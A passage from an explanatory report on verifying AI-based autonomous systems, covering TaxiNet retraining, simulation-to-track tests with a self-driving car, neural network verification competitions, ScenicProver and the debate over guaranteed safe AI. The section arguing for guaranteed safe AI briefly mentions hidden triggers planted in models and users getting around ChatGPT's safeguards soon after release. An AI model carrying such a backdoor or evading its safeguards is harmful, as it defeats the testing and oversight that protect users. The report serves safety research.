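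- **The plane's own shadow:** Performance was erratic on clear afternoons. The researchers noticed that the plane's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon, and when they turned shadows off in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.
- **A crossing runway:** About 1,450 metres along, another runway interrupts the painted markings. Planes starting near it veered off, with scores of around −30, meaning that they ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline.

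The researchers then replaced the network's estimates with the true position and angle and reran the failed cases. The plane met the requirement every time, so the failures came from the network, not the controller.

They retrained the network on new images from the same Scenic program, keeping the training set the same size. One version used random sampling, another used Halton sampling, and a third used extra images from around the crossing and the start of the runway, where the retrained networks still did badly.

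| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained, extra images of weak spots | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The third version rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still drifted several metres off the line there. It did worse than the other two retrained versions elsewhere.

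Most of the improvement came from a more varied training set, and the evidence for training on failures is mixed. In a separate experiment, the researchers further trained the version that scored 82 percent, with 20 percent more images. Adding ordinary images raised the score to 85 percent. Adding failures found by the cross-entropy sampler left it at 82, and adding only images of the crossing lowered it to 73. Fremont and colleagues write that a 14 percent failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

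### From simulation to a test track

A failure found in simulation is useful only if it can also happen in reality. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked whether simulated failures also happened with a real self-driving car at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They worked with LG Electronics, whose simulator contained a detailed copy of the site, and the regional motoring club AAA. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu.

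In the scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The simulations varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they paused. The specification required the car's centre to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre but the side is only 0.95 metres from it, so a pedestrian could come within 2.5 metres at the side without a collision or even a near miss.

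VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, and about 2 percent violated the specification. The researchers plotted the scores and picked seven cases for the track: two failures, three passes close to the failures, and two passes surrounded by other passes. They left out one group of failures because the track equipment could not easily reproduce it. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Choosing the right cases mattered because setting up took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

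The seven cases produced 23 track runs. Of the eight runs of simulated failures, five (62.5 percent) violated the specification, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of simulated passes, 14 (93.3 percent) were safe. The exception was a near miss in one of the borderline cases, where the smallest distance was 1.94 metres on the track and 5.85 in simulation.

Five failures in eight runs, compared with a 2 percent failure rate in simulation, show that the search was good at picking dangerous tests. But eight runs from only two test cases give a poor estimate of how often simulated failures recur in general. Even if the runs were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval would extend from about 24 to 91 percent.

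Some results did not carry over because the track runs did not exactly match the simulated ones. A person started the dummy when a countdown ended, and errors in satellite positioning could shift the car's starting point. The simulator's laser-scanner data was also sparser and its camera images were synthetic, and Apollo ran on different hardware, which changed its timing. Repeating the same test on the track could also give very different results. In one case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs.

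To measure the remaining gap, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs and simulated each five times with the timings recorded on the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch in position or timing. The real and simulated paths differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by about 1 to 4. If the distance were small enough, engineers could transfer a guarantee from simulation to the road, but the researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough for that.

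Researchers inferred likely causes for the six unsafe track runs from the car's logs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. Testing the detector alone would have missed most of these problems.

Simulations have since matched reality more closely in robot manipulation. Results from *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that builds simulated scenes from video, had an average correlation of 0.911 with real results over seven tasks. That is good evidence that simulation can predict which robot controllers work best. It is harder to predict whether a particular failure on a simulated road will recur on a real one, and the 23 track runs remain more direct evidence on that question.

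### Estimating probabilities with VerifAI

The most recent documented use of VerifAI, from October 2026, is a prototype for statistical model checking that Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) built into the toolkit in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*. Instead of searching for failures, this method estimates the probability of meeting a specification by running many randomly sampled simulations and calculating the share that meet it.

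Normally, engineers have to start again for each new route. The prototype instead simulates a straight, a curve, a junction and a roundabout separately, then combines the results to estimate what would happen on a route made of several pieces. A car may enter a junction differently after a straight than it did in the separate junction tests, so the method gives more weight to runs whose starting conditions resemble the end of the previous piece. It also tracks how far the car has already progressed towards violating the specification. For example, if the rule forbids nearly stopping twice, it tracks whether the car has already done so once.

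Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving controller in the simulator MetaDrive on 28 combinations of seven routes and four specifications. In 27 of them, the combined estimate was within about 8 percentage points of the estimate from simulating the whole route. In the other, the combined estimate was 43 percent and the whole-route estimate was 31 percent. With 15 minutes of simulation per route, the average error was 2.9 points, compared with 3.9 for simulating whole routes. When the researchers divided the 15 minutes among the four pieces, the two methods were about equally accurate, so the advantage comes from reusing the same simulations for many routes.

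The method assumes that the controller reacts only to the current situation, and that the separate tests cover the conditions in which cars arrive at each piece. The four specifications, such as not driving slowly for too long, concerned speed and steering, not collisions.

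## The argument over whether formal verification can scale to learned systems

Proving a property of a neural network in isolation is easily confused with giving a guarantee for the car or aircraft that uses it. Network verification has advanced a good deal, but a proof about a network helps a car's passengers only if someone has worked out what the car needs from the network, and in what environment.

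### Proofs about the network itself

The braking car example shows the size of the problem. Each camera image holds 1.8 million colour values, and the networks Seshia's group used in versions of the example had up to 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

A network alone is easier to analyse than a car. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Given enough time, a tool can always decide whether such a network keeps its outputs within stated limits for a stated range of inputs. The general problem is undecidable because it also includes the vehicle's motion.

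The leading tools calculate limits on what each unit can output. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, one unit computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the network adds the two. To prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5, a tool could start with the range of each unit's output, which is 0 to 1. Adding these ranges gives a limit of 2, which is too loose. Straight-line limits are tighter. The first unit's output is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second's is at most (1 − x)/2, so the sum is at most 1. When even these limits are too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as x positive and x negative, and treats each separately. Each unit it splits can double the number of cases, so the tool runs out of time on hard problems.

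An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares the tools on standard hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 tasks. The previous round had 25 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool called α,β-CROWN won both times. In the main track in 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The percentage depends on the choice of tasks, since the competing teams vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. The range of networks is more informative:

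| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about which turn to advise |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label if every colour value shifts by up to 1/255 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Same label under small pixel changes |
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label when one pixel, several or all change slightly |

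VGG-16 has more than twice as many parameters as the largest network in the braking example, so parameter count alone no longer rules out an attempt at verification. The case for scaling is weaker on the properties being verified. Engineers can write real rules for ACAS Xu because its five inputs describe the positions and motion of aircraft. For image networks, nearly all the tasks concern local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when one particular picture changes slightly. A proof for a picture of a car at noon doesn't cover a picture of the same car at dusk, because the two differ by more than a slight change.

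Even local robustness takes a lot of computation to prove. In one benchmark, researchers trained the networks specifically to make proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, one network labelled 83.5 percent of the test pictures correctly. For 66.0 percent, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was right and stayed right when every colour value shifted by up to 2/255. A wider version labelled 85.4 percent correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.3 percent, and 14 percent of its verification tasks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. For shifts of up to 8/255, the researchers used networks trained for that larger shift, which had an accuracy of about 57 percent and a proven share of about 35 percent.

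Work on language is further behind. In the benchmark safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the sentences into two classes, for instance by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers reword a sentence in many ways, draw the smallest box around the resulting points, and use verification tools to try to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same label. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a rewording that nobody tried may fall outside the box. Ladner and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, that works towards verifying large GPT models themselves.

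The tools make mistakes too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. In the long term, the organisers want to require a proof that a separate program can check.

### Learning first and checking afterwards

Barrett and colleagues advocate certificates that extend the idea of checkable proofs to learning, an approach they call certifiable machine learning. It is attractive because nobody has to trust the learning process if the certificate passes an independent check.

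For a controller, a certificate can be a function that assigns a number to every state of the system, much like its energy. If the number falls at every step until the system reaches its target, the system must settle there. For example, if a cart's distance from its target halves each second, the distance itself is a certificate. For harder systems, a neural network can learn the function, but the check that the number always falls must cover every state in the region, not only those in the training data.

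VNN-COMP includes two benchmarks of this type. One, cersyve, covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. A learned function marks out a set of states, and the tool must prove that every state in the set is safe and that no step leads out of it. The other concerns a drone controller and a network of 275 parameters. It replaces the drone's physics with a small neural network that approximates them, so that the tools only have to handle ReLU units. A certificate checked this way holds for the approximation, so someone still has to show that the real drone behaves closely enough like it. These systems also have only a few inputs with known meanings, which a camera does not provide.

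### ScenicProver and the price of a guarantee

In *ScenicProver* (2025), Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, including Seshia, present a tool that calculates a lower bound on the probability that a system meets its specification in the environments a Scenic program describes. They do not attempt a proof that covers every environment. The engineer divides the system into components and writes a contract for each, stating what the component guarantees whenever its assumptions hold. For example, one contract for a braking car requires the controller to brake fully if the measured distance is below a danger threshold.

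ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract. The engineer can prove the contract in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The engineer can also have ScenicProver test it in randomly drawn simulations, or assume that it holds with a stated probability, for instance because a manufacturer guarantees a sensor.

Showing that a system is highly reliable by testing alone can take years. If a system passes each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability pⁿ. The lower bound on p at 99.9 percent confidence is the value at which that streak would have a probability of 0.001. After 1,000 straight passes, the bound is 0.001 to the power of 1/1000, or 99.3 percent. A bound of 99.9999 percent needs about 6.9 million straight passes, which would take about six and a half years if the tests ran one after another at 30 seconds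 each.

Combining components also weakens the guarantee. If one contract holds with probability at least p1 and another with probability at least p2, both hold with probability at least p1 + p2 − 1, because the chances of failure can at most add up. Bounds of 99 and 98 percent allow failures of 1 and 2 percent, so the combined bound is 97 percent. Ten components with bounds of 99 percent each would have a combined bound of only 90 percent. The confidence levels multiply, so two results at 99.9 percent confidence give one at about 99.8 percent.

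Dividing the system helps when some of the evidence is a proof. In the braking study, the car measured the distance ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and used the middle reading, or median. If two readings are accurate to within a certain error, so is the median, however wrong the third is. Vin and colleagues assumed that the radar is accurate when the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. Both conditions held in 35 percent of the simulated situations, which therefore needed no testing, and all the tests were run on the other 65 percent.

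After eight hours, the divided analysis, which used the sensor guarantees, gave a lower bound of 94.59 percent on the probability of keeping a safe distance. The analysis without the guarantees gave 91.55 percent at the same 99.8 percent confidence, a bound the divided analysis had exceeded within 15 minutes. A bound of 94.59 percent still allows a failure in about one run in 18. More testing could not have raised it above 99 percent, because the researchers had assumed a bound of 99 percent for the brakes.

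The second study concerned a drone flying along a wall in wind, with satellite positioning and a camera-based position estimate. In this study, 53 percent of the situations needed no testing. After eight hours, the bound reached 99.81 percent at 99.9 percent confidence, compared with 99.61 percent for testing the whole system. The possible failure rate therefore fell from 0.39 to 0.19 percent, roughly in line with the share of situations left to test. This suggests that proving half the situations safe roughly halves the possible failure rate for the same amount of testing. Reaching one in a million would take a further reduction of almost two thousandfold, so the proofs and assumptions would have to cover nearly everything that can happen.

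Neither study contained a neural network. The braking car's "learned" camera estimate was the true distance plus a little random noise, and the drone's was its true position plus errors. Real detectors make mistakes that depend on what is in the picture, as the taxiing aircraft's trouble with its own shadow showed. ScenicProver can test such a detector as a black box, but these studies don't show what bound would result. The sensor guarantees were also assumptions, and the result applies only to the simulated system. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work, and the track tests at GoMentum Station suggest it can be large.

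A more practical advantage is that engineers who retrain one network can repeat only the tests for that network, whereas they would have to restart a test of the whole car.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to AI in general, including systems more capable than people. Seshia is one of its 17 authors, and the paper lists his verified AI agenda among its central examples. The approach requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which are the Berkeley program's environment model, specification and verifier on a larger scale.

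The case for this approach starts from the weakness of testing. People who try to make a model misbehave may miss a serious fault, and someone could plant a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that tests rest on assumptions. If a car drives a million miles without trouble, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Even under constant conditions, the million miles are weaker evidence than they seem, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of completing that distance without a failure.

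Critics reply that a proof is about symbols, and nobody can model the physical world well enough for the proof to carry over. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain faults in the program but did not prove that the rover would land safely. The two sides are closer on this point than they seem. The definition of guaranteed safe AI makes every guarantee relative to a world model, and it allows a bound on the probability of harm where a proof cannot be obtained. But it also requires the world model to cover all the AI's potential future effects that matter to the specification, preferably by including more than can really happen.

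Whether formal verification can scale to learned systems depends on what has to be modelled. It works for a machine's own motion, as in the SOTER drone, whose safety proof covers any command the unverified controller might issue because physics limits how far a drone can fly in a fraction of a second. Verification fails for other people on an open road, because a useful model has to rule out some of what they might do, and the guarantee is lost if a driver does one of those things.

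A second objection concerns harms that are hard to define. Critics argue that proving a DNA synthesiser can never make anything dangerous would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Defenders answer that they want narrower properties, such as a synthesiser that cannot make certain listed pathogens. This partly answers the objection, because checking a sequence against a list requires no model of the body. But it gives up part of the original goal, since a dangerous sequence missing from the list would pass. Seshia's narrower requirement for the car, about objects its sensors can detect, was a similar compromise, but meeting it had to imply meeting the original requirement for a few seconds. Blocking the listed pathogens does not imply that the synthesiser is safe in the original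 sense.

The critics also note that a proof applies to a design, and the built machine may differ from that design because of a manufacturing defect or a deliberate change. SOTER's simulated crashes, which happened because a processor missed its timing, are a mild example. Inspection and monitoring can reduce the problem, but they provide the ordinary kind of evidence that the proof was meant to improve on.

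Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. The example supports mathematical models more than proof, because engineers made bridges safe with calculation, safety margins, materials tests and inspections, without proving that a bridge cannot fall.

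### What AI-written proofs change

When this dispute began in 2024, the critics accepted that AI would help write proofs but doubted that it would soon help with models and specifications. Their prediction about proofs quickly came true. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean.

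Work on software followed in October, when Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working on the compiled code that the processor runs. Anthropic did this with Theorem, a formal methods firm. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed.

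The Berkeley group has also benefited from using AI to write proofs. Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the braking study by hand, which took significant time. The drone study was about as complex, but the programming agent Claude Code wrote its proofs in a few minutes. Nobody has to trust Claude for this, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove directly from the contracts and Lean checks the proofs. AI can also help build the verifiers themselves. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck with Claude Code in two months, and it came second in VNN-COMP 2026, settling 3,108 tasks with no incorrect answers.

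The software result depended on having a specification already available. The 123 libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether they crash. According to OpenNET, Anthropic's method automatically converted those tests into formal statements. The proofs show that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of one type of processor running Linux. "Does not crash" means the same for every program, and a processor has a published manual. A pedestrian detector has no equivalent of either, and it can miss a pedestrian even when its software runs without error.

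Even for software, a proof covers only what the model includes. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how testing a verified compression program with random inputs revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the proof did not cover. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification services, but the evidence from the 123 libraries supports their argument.

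AI is starting to write specifications too. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), Claude produced "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 percent of the problems in a benchmark for verified programming. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that chose what to specify in three existing codebases, proved more than 1,200 theorems, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. These results weaken the claim that specification must remain human work, at least for ordinary programs, where a reader can compare the formal statement with what the code should do.

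Environment models are harder to check in this way. A language model can already draft a Scenic program, as Gemini did for the near-accidents in ScenicRules, and a proof assistant can confirm that a conclusion follows from it. But neither tool can establish how often drivers in a particular city pull out without looking. Someone has to measure that on the road, and again when traffic changes.
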